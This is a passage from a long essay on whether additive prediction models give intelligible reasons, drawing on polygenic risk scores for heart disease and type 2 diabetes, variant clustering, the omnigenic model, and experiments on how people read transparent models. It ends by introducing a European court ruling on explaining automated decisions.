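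The table of weights doesn't show how much of the total comes from the home. A school that used the score to pick pupils might tell a rejected girl that her genetic score was low, when the score partly reflected her parents' poverty. She could see every weight and still have the wrong explanation. Woodward and Kendler think the same inflation can occur with traits other than education, though they do not measure it for heart disease.

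Parents pass on one of their two letters at each position at random, so James Madole and Paige Harden have likened the differences between siblings to a randomised trial, and some geneticists think that sibling comparisons also solve the problem of causation. These comparisons account for the home environment, but they can't show which letter affects the risk of heart disease, because a child who inherits a marker nearly always inherits the neighbouring ones too.

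A 1972 thought experiment by Christopher Jencks and colleagues shows that even a real genetic cause can be a poor explanation. In it, a society denies red-haired children good food and good schools, so the variants for red hair predict little education. These variants would pass Woodward and Kendler's test, since changing them would change a child's hair colour and the child would then do better at school. Comparing siblings would not remove the association, because a red-haired girl would fare worse than her dark-haired brother. Woodward and Kendler accept that the genes are a cause here, but an unstable one, because their effect would disappear if people stopped discriminating. An explanation of why these children left school early would have to mention the discrimination, and no polygenic score has a term for it.

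### Linear scores against neural networks

People who object to unexplained computer decisions often ask for a simpler model, and the usual reply is that it would be less accurate. People who build genetic scores have mostly not had to choose between simplicity and accuracy.

Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, trained and tested neural networks on 28 traits using data from 125,000 people in UK Biobank. Unlike an additive score, a neural network can learn that a variant matters only in combination with another. The researchers ran each network with and without this ability and compared both versions with additive scores from the PGS Catalog. The ability improved the networks by about 7%, but at the median they still achieved only 93% of the additive scores' accuracy, or 95% when the networks and the additive scores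 both included information about people's circumstances and habits.

Even the 7% may overstate how much combinations of genes matter. Suppose a harmful letter is missing from the data, but two nearby letters are each an imperfect sign of it. Someone with both may be much more likely to have the harmful letter than someone with just one. A network can learn this combination, and the two letters will then seem to interact even though neither has any effect. When Kelemen and colleagues created artificial traits with no interactions, the networks that could learn combinations still did 3.7% better than those that could not.

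Others have had more success with neural networks. *Modeling gene interactions in polygenic prediction via geometric deep learning* reports that its network, PRS-Net, explained 8.5% more of the variation in height than competing methods, and 11.6% more for body mass index. These are relative gains, so if a competing method explained 10% of the variation in body mass index, PRS-Net would explain about 11.2%. For blood cell traits, *Machine learning optimized polygenic scores for blood cell traits identify sex-specific trajectories* found no improvement from non-linear models. On present evidence, a clinic that uses an additive score loses little accuracy, if any. It also can't make the score easier to understand by switching to a simpler type of model, because an additive model is already simple.

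The success of additive scores is surprising, because genes and their products interact constantly inside cells. But an additive score can capture much of the variation in a risk that comes entirely from interaction. Suppose an extra risk arises only in people who have both of two variants, and half the population has each variant, independently of the other. The best additive formula assigns half the extra risk to each variant and explains two-thirds of the variation in that risk. A doctor who read the weights as effects would tell a patient with only one of the variants that she carried half the extra risk, when she carried none.

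Serpico calls additivity an idealisation, meaning an assumption that deliberately misrepresents something for a purpose. He identifies two more in polygenic scores, namely that genetic risk follows a bell curve and that single DNA letters are the right level at which to look for the genetic differences that matter. He worries that geneticists inherited these assumptions from models with different aims. Fisher could treat genes as interchangeable small effects because he wanted to show that two theories of inheritance were compatible, whereas clinics want to advise a particular patient.

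The results of Kelemen and colleagues address part of this concern, since they suggest that additivity does little harm to prediction. Serpico accepts that some flaws in association studies may matter little for prediction, but he points out that supporters of precision medicine also hope to use the scores to choose treatments for individuals. Whether a patient carries half of an extra risk or none of it matters a good deal for that choice.

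### Clinical use in 2025 and 2026

Polygenic scores for heart disease are still outside routine care. In May 2026, Adejumo and colleagues reviewed 43 studies from the literature up to July 2025 and reported that no official guidelines covered polygenic scores in clinical practice. They recommended treating the scores as an addition to established risk assessment and said the scores' role in routine practice was still under investigation.

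Their main reason was that the score added little accuracy, not that it lacked an explanation. Adding a polygenic score to the usual clinical facts typically raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03. *Polygenic risk and incident coronary heart disease in a large multiethnic cohort* reports a test of a commercial score on 63,070 people followed from 2007 to 2022. On a similar measure, the clinical calculator scored 0.747 alone and 0.751 with the polygenic score added. The polygenic score did separate people to some extent, since those in the top fifth had 1.66 times the risk of those in the bottom fifth.

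Using a typical coronary disease score to screen a whole population would miss most future patients. According to *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, the score identifies 12% of them if a clinic sets the cut-off so that it wrongly flags 5% of the people who will stay healthy. About one in nine of those flagged would develop the disease within ten years, compared with one in twenty of the population.

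Patel and Khera are more hopeful, and Khera is a co-inventor on a patent application for using genetic scores to guide treatment. They stress that a score can be calculated from birth, decades before cholesterol or blood pressure indicates a risk. Among people at borderline risk on the standard calculator, lifetime risk ranged from 11.3% in the lowest fifth on a polygenic score to 34.1% in the highest. Yet doctors across three American health systems had prescribed statins, which lower cholesterol, only slightly more often to people in the top fifth (25.0%) than to everyone else (23.8%).

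Some evidence suggests that such treatment would help. In a combined analysis of trials in people without heart disease, statins cut the risk by 3.6 percentage points in the group with the highest genetic risk and by 1.3 points in everyone else. Doctors would have to treat about 28 people in the high-risk group to prevent one case, compared with about 77 in the rest. The researchers looked at the genetic scores only after the trials had finished, so this evidence is weaker than a trial designed for the purpose would provide. If the result is confirmed, a doctor would have a good reason to offer a statin to a patient with a high score, even though neither of them knew what was raising her risk.

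Patients sometimes act on their polygenic score. In one trial, participants whose risk estimate included the score had more statin prescriptions and lower LDL cholesterol after six months than those whose estimate left it out. Another small study found no change in cholesterol or behaviour. Adejumo and colleagues also cite a small randomised trial in which people who learned of a high score and received genetic counselling were more likely to start statins, but the trial did not measure whether they had fewer heart attacks.

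Many of the uses that researchers have tried or proposed count people above some percentile as high risk. But another laboratory using a different score may place the same patient at a very different percentile. *Population Performance and Individual Agreement of Coronary Artery Disease Polygenic Risk Scores* (Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 coronary scores in 171,095 American volunteers and dropped two that ranked people the wrong way round. The other 48 predicted disease about equally well across the whole population, but 84% of people were in the top fifth on at least one score and in the bottom fifth on at least one other.

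That figure sounds worse than it is, because with 48 attempts most people will get some extreme results. The standard for "equally well" was also loose. Abramowitz and colleagues combined each score with age and sex, which account for much of the predictive power, so quite weak scores could count as equal to strong ones. A stricter comparison uses only the two scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best. Their agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. A patient at the 90th percentile on one has only about an even chance of being in the top fifth on the other.

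*Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* (Clifton, Collister and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of published scores for breast cancer, high blood pressure and dementia. The two scores in each pair were almost equally accurate, but at least a fifth of the variants in the older score had no equivalent in the newer one.

Companies already sell coronary scores to doctors and directly to the public, and some keep their weights secret. If one company rated a patient as high risk and another rated her as average, published weights would let her check both companies' addition and find the variants on which they differed, but she could not tell from the weights which company was closer to the truth about her.

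## Diabetes scores divided into biological groups

A clinic can't tell a patient with a high heart score what is wrong in her body, because nobody knows what most of the variants in the score do. Researchers on type 2 diabetes have come closer to an explanation by sorting diabetes variants into groups with names such as "beta cell" and "obesity", so a patient can get a score for each group as well as a total.

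Diabetes suits this approach because doctors already know several ways it can develop. Blood sugar rises when the beta cells of the pancreas release too little insulin, the hormone that makes tissues take up sugar. It also rises when tissues stop responding properly to insulin, often because of obesity and sometimes because the body stores fat in the wrong places.

### Sorting variants by their other effects

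Geneticists group variants by looking at what other traits each one is associated with. In the lending example, an analyst could discover that steadiness of income lay behind 2,500 features by checking whether they varied together across applicants. This doesn't work for variants, because people inherit variants on different chromosomes independently, even when those variants act on the same organ.

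Suppose two variants each multiply the odds of diabetes by 1.03, so they have the same weight in the score. Suppose also that other studies show that people with the first variant release less insulin after a sugary drink, while people with the second are heavier and have more insulin in their blood. The first variant probably affects the beta cells and the second probably affects body weight, but the score's table of weights shows no difference between them.

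Udler, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Type 2 diabetes genetic loci informed by multi-trait associations point to disease*, applied this idea to 94 variants and 47 traits, including insulin levels, body fat and blood lipids. Their method looks for a few typical profiles which, added together in different amounts, roughly reproduce the profile of every variant. In symbols,

X ≈ WH

where X holds the associations between variants and traits, W shows how strongly each variant belongs to each group, and H holds the groups' profiles. The method penalises extra groups, and a variant can belong to more than one. In 82% of runs it settled on five groups, and in nearly all the others on four.

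Two of the five groups concerned the beta cells. Variants in one group raised proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin, and variants in the other lowered it. The remaining three groups concerned obesity, lipodystrophy (an unusual distribution of body fat), and the liver's handling of fats.

The researchers chose these names from each group's strongest traits, then checked the names against data they had not used to form the groups. These data show which stretches of DNA control genes in which tissues. Variants in the liver group tended to lie in stretches active in the liver, those in the lipodystrophy group in stretches active in fat tissue, and those in the main beta-cell group in stretches active in the pancreas. This is much better support than a lender has for a heading such as "text messages".

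However, only 62 of the 94 variants belonged to any group strongly enough for Udler and colleagues to count them in its score.

### Eight groups, one of them residual

Suzuki, Hatzikotoulas and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity in type 2 diabetes pathophysiology*, had far more data. They combined studies of 2,535,601 people, 428,452 of whom had type 2 diabetes, and found 1,289 separate variants associated with the disease. They used 37 traits to sort the variants into eight groups, this time assigning each variant to exactly one group.

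| Group | Variants | What the risk versions tend to go with |
|---|---|---|
| Beta cell, more proinsulin | 91 | High blood sugar, low insulin, high proinsulin |
| Beta cell, less proinsulin | 89 | High blood sugar, low insulin, low proinsulin |
| Obesity | 233 | High body mass index and body fat |
| Lipodystrophy | 45 | High insulin, little fat on the hips and thighs |
| Liver and lipid metabolism | 3 | More fat in the liver, less cholesterol in the blood |
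| Metabolic syndrome | 166 | High blood sugar, blood pressure and triglycerides |
| Body fat | 273 | More body fat, but no strong link to body mass index |
| Residual glycaemic | 389 | High blood sugar |

The largest group, "glycaemic", has the least informative name. The word refers to blood sugar, and doctors define diabetes by high blood sugar, so a patient told that she scores high in this group learns little more than that she has variants for diabetes. The group does have some biological basis, since its variants tend to lie in DNA that is active in the pancreas. The body fat group has a clearer name, but its variants showed no significant link to any of the cell types tested.

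Assigning every variant to one group also hides uncertainty. *Genetic Risk Scores for Diabetes Diagnosis and Precision Medicine*, a 2019 review, called it questionable to assume that a variant acts in only one way. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledged that their method could force a variant into a group that fits it badly, but found that the variants in the three new groups (metabolic syndrome, body fat and residual glycaemic) were no more scattered than those in the other five.

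The number of groups depends on the method and the traits available. Udler's team first found five groups, then ten when it included more traits, according to *Multi-ancestry Polygenic Mechanisms of Type 2 Diabetes Elucidate Disease Processes*, and later work found twelve. Three of the five new groups each involved abnormal levels of a single substance in the blood, such as the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. A doctor could measure that enzyme but would still have to explain how it relates to the patient's diabetes.

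### What the groups predict that the total does not

Suzuki and colleagues calculated group scores for up to 279,552 other people and adjusted for the total score, which in effect compares people with the same total. Each standard deviation increase in the obesity score was associated with 4% higher odds of coronary disease, while the same increase in the score for beta cells with more proinsulin was associated with 4% lower odds. The total score had no clear association with coronary disease, perhaps because these opposite effects cancelled out.

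The differences were larger for kidney failure among people who already had diabetes, with odds 19% higher for the obesity group and 17% lower for the beta-cell group. In six clinical trials with up to 29,827 diabetic patients, each standard deviation increase in the obesity score was associated with a 15% higher risk of hospitalization for heart failure. No group score helped predict a severe form of diabetic eye disease, but each standard deviation increase in the total score was associated with 32% higher odds. High blood sugar damages the eyes whatever its cause, so the total score may be what matters for this disease.

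Udler and colleagues had found that a high beta-cell score went with more coronary disease, not less. The two results need not conflict. Udler's team didn't hold total genetic risk of diabetes constant, so people with higher beta-cell scores also had a higher total risk, and diabetes itself damages the arteries. When Suzuki's team held the total constant, people with more risk from beta-cell variants necessarily had less from other groups, including obesity. A doctor explaining what a beta-cell score means for the heart therefore has to specify a comparison group, as a lender does when explaining a credit score.

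### A patient with an ordinary total

A woman with type 2 diabetes could have an exactly average total score and an obesity score 2 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 98% of people's. If every variant contributes equally to the variation in the total, the 233 obesity variants account for 18% of that variation, and her obesity score raises her total by about 0.85 standard deviations. Her scores for the other seven groups together lower it by the same amount.

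Her doctor would have nothing to report from the total alone, but the group scores would let him tell her that she has an unusually strong inherited tendency towards the kind of diabetes that goes with weight gain. He could also tell her that her odds of kidney failure are about 1.4 times (1.19 × 1.19) those of a diabetic patient with the same total and an average obesity score. If 2% of such patients develop kidney failure, her risk would be about 2.8%. Compared with the same patients, her risk of going into hospital with heart failure is about 1.3 times as high, and her odds of coronary disease are only 8% higher.

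This comes much closer to an intelligible reason than "9p21" did for the heart patient. The woman can understand it, connect it to her kidneys, and compare it with her history of weight gain, though that comparison isn't decisive. Udler and colleagues warned that the features associated with a high group score might be too slight for a clinician to recognise in one person, and that a patient's environment could mask them. If the woman has always been slim, she may have the tendency but have resisted it, or the group may describe her badly. By contrast, the patient with the damaged LDLR gene had a blood test that could contradict the explanation.

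The doctor also shouldn't tell her that obesity genes gave her diabetes. Her total is average, so her genes as a whole, as far as the score measures them, made her no more likely than the average person to get it.

Her high obesity score is also less unusual than it sounds. If the eight group scores are independent, about one person in six will be at least 2 standard deviations above the mean on one of them, even if the researchers had sorted the variants at random. Udler and colleagues found that about 30% of some 17,000 diabetic patients were in the top tenth for exactly one of their five groups, and they noted that chance alone would produce this. So the scores don't show that patients fall into five natural types, and most patients will have no group that stands out. Her obesity score is worth mentioning because of the evidence linking that group to weight and to complications.

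### Tests in patients and on treatment

More recent studies have looked for signs of the groups in patients' bodies. *Genetic subtypes of type 2 diabetes are distinguished through the lens of abdominal MRI* (2025) compared scores for Suzuki's eight groups with abdominal scans. Some agreement was guaranteed, because four of the 37 traits that defined the groups came from scans. *Type 2 diabetes pathway-specific polygenic risk scores elucidate heterogeneity in clinical presentation* extended this work to 18,217 Chinese patients and examined how their disease progressed.

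The biology of most individual variants is still poorly understood. According to a 2026 study of Finnish men, *Plasma metabolite association profiles for type 2 diabetes genetic clusters*, earlier research could match only 22% of the variants in the eight groups to a genetic signal for some substance in the blood.

A reason would help a patient most if it helped her doctor choose a drug. *Genetic and Clinical Determinants of Variation in Drug Response*, a 2026 study of patients in Scotland and UK Biobank, examined six classes of diabetes drug. People with a higher total score responded better to sulfonylureas, which make the beta cells release more insulin. The difference was only 0.46 units on a measure of long-term blood sugar where 48 is the threshold for diagnosing diabetes. With six classes tested, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in thirteen.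 A 2025 review, *Clinical use of polygenic scores in type 2 diabetes*, concluded that the proposed subtypes of diabetes were not yet ready for clinical use, and suggested that most patients probably had a mixture of causes.

### The omnigenic proposal

Suzuki's team had nearly fourteen times as many variants as Udler's, but many of the additional variants went into the vaguer groups. The three new groups contain 64% of all the variants, and these variants have slightly weaker effects on average than those in the other five groups. This is roughly what we would expect from the theory that Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) proposed in *An expanded view of complex traits*.

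They first estimated that more than 100,000 variants, scattered widely across the genome, each have an independent effect on height, and that the typical variant in the genome is associated with a difference of just 0.14 millimetres. For schizophrenia and two immune diseases, they sorted genes by function and found that a category's share of the inherited risk depended mainly on how many genes it contained. "Protein binding" contributed the most for all three diseases because it was the largest category. A patient could be correctly told that her risk came mostly from protein binding and still learn nothing about her illness.

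Boyle and colleagues suggested an omnigenic model, in which each disease has a modest number of core genes that affect it directly. In this model, nearly every other gene active in the relevant tissue is a peripheral gene, which affects the core genes slightly because the cell's control networks are so interconnected. Suppose a disease has 100 core genes and 10,000 peripheral genes, and variants near a core gene contribute twenty times as much to the variation in risk as variants near a peripheral gene. The peripheral genes would still account for 83% of that variation (10,000 parts out of 12,000).

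On this view, most of the variants in a diabetes score would have no specific connection with diabetes. A variant might slightly alter a gene for routine cell maintenance and eventually affect insulin through a long chain of other genes, an effect too indirect to give a doctor a useful reason.

However, the model doesn't rule out naming groups of variants. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, put it into mathematical form:

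Y = average + γ₁(x₁ − x̄₁) + … + γ_M(x_M − x̄_M) + everything else

Here Y is the trait, each x is the activity of one of M core genes, x̄ is that gene's average activity, and γ is the effect of one unit of activity. Peripheral genes don't appear in the formula because they affect the trait only by changing core genes' activity. They still matter a great deal, since about 70% of the inherited variation in a typical gene's activity comes from variants elsewhere in the genome.

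This formula is also an additive score, but it could be short. If the omnigenic model is right and M is small, the activity of a few core genes summarises the effects of thousands of variants, as steadiness of income could summarise 2,500 facts about a borrower. Variants that affect diabetes risk through the same core genes should also have similar effects on insulin and body fat, so sorting them by those effects could work even if nobody learns what each variant does. Sorting will work badly for variants that affect many unrelated core genes in different directions, and some of the 389 residual variants may do this.

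### Replies to the proposal

*Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model* (2018) argued that assuming a disease has relatively few core genes may underestimate how complex common diseases are. It recommended that researchers focus on dividing patients into groups instead of searching for core genes. If a disease has no core genes, or thousands of them, reasons are harder to find because there is no longer a short formula.

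Elliot Gershon and Ney Alliey-Rodriguez suggested that a single diagnosis such as schizophrenia may cover several distinct diseases, which would make it look more complicated than it is. People who divide up diabetes scores hope the same is true of diabetes. In their reply to critics, *The Omnigenic Model* (2017), Boyle and colleagues partly agreed, but doubted that merging a few diseases could explain so many genes unless each disease already involved most of the genome. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* later supported them by showing that even the level of urate in the blood, a much simpler trait than diabetes, can depend on a huge number of variants. Splitting a diabetes score into parts such as beta-cell function and body fat therefore produces shorter sums, but each probably still includes many variants.

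Xin He proposed that variants might change a cell's general state without acting through particular core genes, and Boyle and colleagues accepted this as plausible. Such a state might be easy to name, such as "inflamed", or it might not fit any category people have.

Newer evidence is more favorable to the idea of biological groups. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects*, a review from July 2026, reports that experiments that disturb genes support the distinction between core and peripheral genes. It also argues that gene networks consist of modules, which limit how far a variant's effects spread from one biological process to another. If so, more of the weak variants should belong mainly to a single process, and larger studies may be able to sort them by process.

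### Networks built from known gene interactions

Another way to recover biological names is to build them into the model from the start, as PRS-Net does. This is the neural network that beat additive scores for height and body mass index. As *Modeling gene interactions in polygenic prediction via geometric deep learning* explains, the network first adds up the variants in and around each gene to get a small score for that gene. It then uses a database of known protein interactions to adjust each gene's score based on the genes whose proteins interact with its own. Finally, it combines the genes, giving each an "attention" weight that is meant to show how much that gene matters.

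PRS-Net predicted all eight diseases in the study better than competing methods, improving the AUC by 0.7% to 6.9%. Diabetes was not among the eight. For Alzheimer's disease, the model gave 142 genes significantly more attention in patients than in healthy people, and earlier research had already linked 15 of the top 20 to the disease. Without the interaction network, the model picked out only three genes. Scrambling the network also made the model's predictions substantially worse, so the biological knowledge seems to contribute.

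But a list of 142 genes is still long, and some of the names may be misleading. The top Alzheimer's genes include APOE, which has a well-known effect on the disease, along with its neighbours on chromosome 19, APOC1, APOC2 and APOC4. The network may have wrongly attributed some of APOE's effect to these neighbours, just as an association study can link a disease to a harmless DNA letter because it sits beside a harmful one. PRS-Net's score is also no longer a simple sum, so a patient couldn't check hers by adding.

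### How much of the score has a name

There seems to be no published figure for how much of a full diabetes score's accuracy comes from the named groups, but counts of variants give a partial answer. Two-thirds of Udler's variants belonged clearly to a group, and 70% of Suzuki's were outside the residual group. *Defining type 2 diabetes polygenic risk scores through colocalization and network-based clustering* (2024) applied a stricter test, which required evidence that the same variant probably affected both diabetes and another metabolic trait. Of 243 regions of the genome linked to diabetes, 146 (60%) passed.

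These counts cover only variants with a well-established link to diabetes, and the most accurate scores also use many weaker ones. According to *Phenotypic and genetic classification of diabetes*, recent scores with thousands of variants reach an AUC of 0.73 after adjustment for age and sex.

A rough calculation suggests that all 1,289 of Suzuki's variants together would give an AUC of about 0.69. This assumes that each variant has the average effect reported for the new or the older groups, and that 30% of the copies in the population are the risk version. Leaving out the residual group would reduce the AUC to 0.66, and using only the five older groups would reduce it to 0.63. The last figure is probably too low, because the older groups include a few variants with much larger effects, notably one near the gene TCF7L2.

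If this is roughly right, a diabetes score could keep much of its accuracy while using only variants from groups with informative names. A patient who asked which groups raised her score could then get a meaningful answer, but her doctor could explain a high score within the obesity group only as a sum over 233 variants.

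## Experiments with people who can see the whole model

Nobody seems to have tested how well a patient can follow a sum over 233 variants. But researchers have given people much shorter sums with every weight visible and measured what they could do with them.

### Guessing what a model will predict

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues describe four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they couldn't choose them afterwards to suit the data.

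Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from an additive model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, its maintenance fee and its distance from the subway. Some people got a model that used all eight. Others got one that used only two:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Half the people assigned to each model saw its weights, and half saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same prediction for nearly all the apartments when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

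The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and another 250 with no model. After practicing on ten apartments, participants with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were by far the best at guessing its predictions, and people who saw all eight weights were the worst. The average errors of these two groups differed by $129,000, on apartments with an average price of $1.2 million. The other two figures below are approximate and derived from the published test statistics.

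| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | Smallest error | About $74,000 larger |
| Eight features | $129,000 larger | About $108,000 larger |

Seeing the weights helped participants a lot when the model had two features. With eight features it didn't help and may have done slight harm, though that difference is close to what chance could produce. A model that takes eight multiplications would probably meet Lipton's standard for simulatability, which is that a person can work through the model in a reasonable time. But each participant was paid a flat $2.50 regardless of accuracy, so few had much reason to use a calculator.

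Being able to predict the model made almost no difference to how people used it. On typical apartments, people who saw the model's two weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-feature model. The four groups' own price estimates differed in accuracy by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average price. All four groups did better than people with no model, but would have done better still by copying their model's predictions.

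A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people gave a first estimate for every apartment before they saw any model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who adopts the model's figure scores 1, and someone who moves halfway toward it scores 0.5. Scores again did not differ significantly between people who saw two weights and people with the hidden eight-feature model.

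### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The researchers also tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million because they added so much for each bathroom. The researchers had expected people who could see the weights to be better at spotting the problem.

They were worse. In the first experiment, their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the model's inflated price than those of people who couldn't see the weights. This effect was small, about 0.19 standard deviations, but it rose to about 0.34 in the second experiment. The researchers also used a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000 and that the two-feature model priced at $1.19 million. The results for this apartment were less consistent, although people who saw the weights still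 made worse estimates of its price.

In the third experiment the disadvantage disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that displaying the weights overloads people with information, so they miss what is odd about the apartment. People who have already priced the apartment themselves have had a chance to notice. Another possible cause of the disadvantage is that, in the first two experiments, people who could simulate the model had just written down its inflated price as their guess and may have stuck close to that number.

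The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model, with 800 people. Half saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the two groups did not differ significantly when they were warned.

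This fits the overload explanation but doesn't establish it. The warning also told people to take the unusual layout into account, which might have closed the gap between the groups whatever its cause. Nobody measured where participants were looking, and two weights are not much to take in. Perhaps people who could see three bathrooms at $350,000 each found the price convincing because they could see how it added up. If so, the problem would be false reassurance, which a shorter list would not fix.

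The visible weights did help the researchers find the flaw. They designed the odd apartments after noticing how much the model added to its predicted price for an extra bathroom. *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, a later paper by two of them (Wortman Vaughan and Wallach), argues that what makes a model intelligible depends on who needs to understand it and why. A refused borrower may want to know what would change the decision, while an engineer wants to find faults. But even an engineer would struggle to find a fault by reading the weights of the 2,500-feature lending model, where none stands out.

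### Later experiments with weights and reasons

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from an additive model of six features, such as temperature and time of day. About half saw a curve for each feature showing what it added to the prediction. Of the 280, 180 had to decide in advance whether to rely on the model. In that group, 63.9% of those who saw the curves chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a gap that chance could easily produce. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model much more, from 51.1% to 73.9%.

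People who saw the curves made slightly smaller errors on average, 109 bicycles against 116, but this difference was not significant either. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably. They also showed the curves only once, before the choice, and didn't check whether anyone studied them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what makes people willing to use a model than of whether they understood it.

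*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested understanding more directly. Its 340 participants tried to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some saw a table of weights, some a decision tree, and some both. The weights came from a simpler model that imitated the network, so nobody saw the network itself. Weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms.

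Participants also had to find the smallest change to one attribute that would reverse the network's answer. They found this harder than predicting the answer, but it is closer to what a refused borrower needs to do. In the 2,500-feature model, the task would usually be impossible because no single feature changes the total enough.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that when the values were large, trying to approximate the sum worked less well than relying on the contributions of individual attributes. A borrower with 2,500 small contributions could not rely on individual ones in this way.

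Some people don't benefit even from a correct explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants with fully correct explanations predicted the model's output correctly 69% of the time on average, but they split into people who did very well and people who stayed close to guessing. Reading plots also takes some skill. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people, from novices to experts, on a type of model that is additive within stated conditions. Even after instructions on how to read its plots, they got about one in six warm-up questions wrong.

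Two recent studies used refused loans. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) asked people to choose the more useful of two pieces of feedback. In one example, a bank has refused a woman called Cora a loan of $14,318. It can tell her that it would have refused her even $1,397, with or without adding "because your Age is 57". According to the paper's subtitle, people preferred the more elaborate kind of feedback. The added clause sounds more like a reason, but preferring it doesn't mean that people understood why her age would lead the bank to refuse even the smaller loan.

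*The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed experts explanations of two loan refusals and asked what European data protection law requires of such explanations. The lender's model had correctly classified one applicant as high-risk and had misclassified the other. Whether the model was right made no particular difference to the experts' answers. However, they were judging how useful and understandable the explanations were, not looking for errors, so the result does not establish the more worrying conclusion that people cannot tell the explanation of a mistaken refusal from that of a sound one.

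### What patients understand from a polygenic report

Patients have more at stake than study participants paid $2.50 to price apartments. Flores, Harkin and colleagues (2026), in *A mixed-methods exploration of stakeholder experiences and perspectives*, surveyed Swedish women aged 30 to 49 who had received a polygenic score for breast cancer by email. The report gave each woman her score as a percentile, her ten-year risk, and her risk relative to the average. It also included a breakdown of variants that raised and lowered her risk, so these women had some of the detail that a heart patient could get from a public file of weights.

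In the first survey, four to six weeks later, about 75% of the 400 women agreed that the explanations were understandable. In the second, after nine months, 82% of the 289 women agreed. But in their comments, women called the report "hard to interpret" and "very academic", and half of the written comments asked for changes such as simpler language, clearer pictures or a plain statement of the risk category. One woman with a medical degree said she still "had to ponder a bit". Many wanted to know what they should do next.

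The surveys asked women whether they understood but did not test their understanding. The figures also depend on how the researchers counted, because elsewhere the paper reports that among 281 women from the second survey, at least 97% of every subgroup said they understood. In that survey, 88% of women thought taking the test had been the right decision, so evidently many people can be content with a score without finding it easy to follow.

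A list of genes can be confusing. CanRisk estimates cancer risk from family history, genes and other facts. *Improving the communication of multifactorial cancer risk assessment results for different audiences* describes patients and members of the public thinking aloud as they read CanRisk's original report. They felt overwhelmed, and found the polygenic scores among the hardest parts. "What are all these genes? What do they mean?" one asked. A geneticist couldn't have explained most of the variants in a polygenic score, as the heart score showed.

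Better design can help with part of this. *Development and pilot testing of a prostate cancer polygenic risk report* describes interviews with eight men, who found it easier to understand their risk from rows of small figures showing how many men in a group would get the disease. Such a picture shows a man how large his risk is but not why it is that large, and none of these studies asked patients to explain why their score was high or low.

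### From eight features to thousands

All these experiments used models with few features. *CoAX* (2026) varied the number from one to nine, but used computer simulations instead of human participants. In November 2026, *Overlooked and Underutilized* was still calling for studies of how the size of an explanation affects people's performance on data of this kind.

We can safely infer without an experiment that nobody will simulate a model with 2,500 features by hand. It is much less certain whether people could still get a usable reason from such a model. In the apartment study, all eight features had plain names, and the longer model kept the same heavy weights on bathrooms and floor area as the shorter one. The study therefore varied the number of features without making them all weak or hard to name. Its participants were also taking advice from a model, whereas a borrower is subject to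 a model's decision.

A better experiment would vary these things separately while keeping the predictions the same. It could use the two lenders described earlier, whose tables of weights are identical even though only one lender's features reflect an underlying factor, steadiness of income. Participants should have a spreadsheet and plenty of time, because the experiment isn't meant to test how fast they do arithmetic.

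Researchers could show people the four largest deductions from a refused applicant's score and the four largest from an approved applicant's, then ask which applicant was refused. With 2,500 features, someone who perfectly compares the totals of these deductions will be right only about 55% of the time, so the researchers would need roughly 800 judgements to distinguish that from guessing. They could also put mistakes into an applicant's records and test whether people can find them and tell which ones would have changed the decision.

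Some participants should get four reasons picked at random. If they feel as well informed as people who get the real ones, then feeling informed is a poor measure of understanding. The researchers would have to ask separately whether people accept the decision, because a borrower may understand a refusal and still think it unfair, or accept it without understanding it.

The most important measure would be whether people can raise an objection relevant to the decision, as judged by someone who knows how the model works. Telling the first lender's applicants about "irregular income" ought to help them do this. If the second lender's applicants do equally well with only the weights, people can get intelligible reasons from a model even when no concept summarises it.

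## A European court ruling that a formula is not an explanation

In the European Union, a person harmed by an automated decision can demand an explanation good enough to help her contest it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, confirmed this in February 2025 in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. It also ruled that a company can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula.

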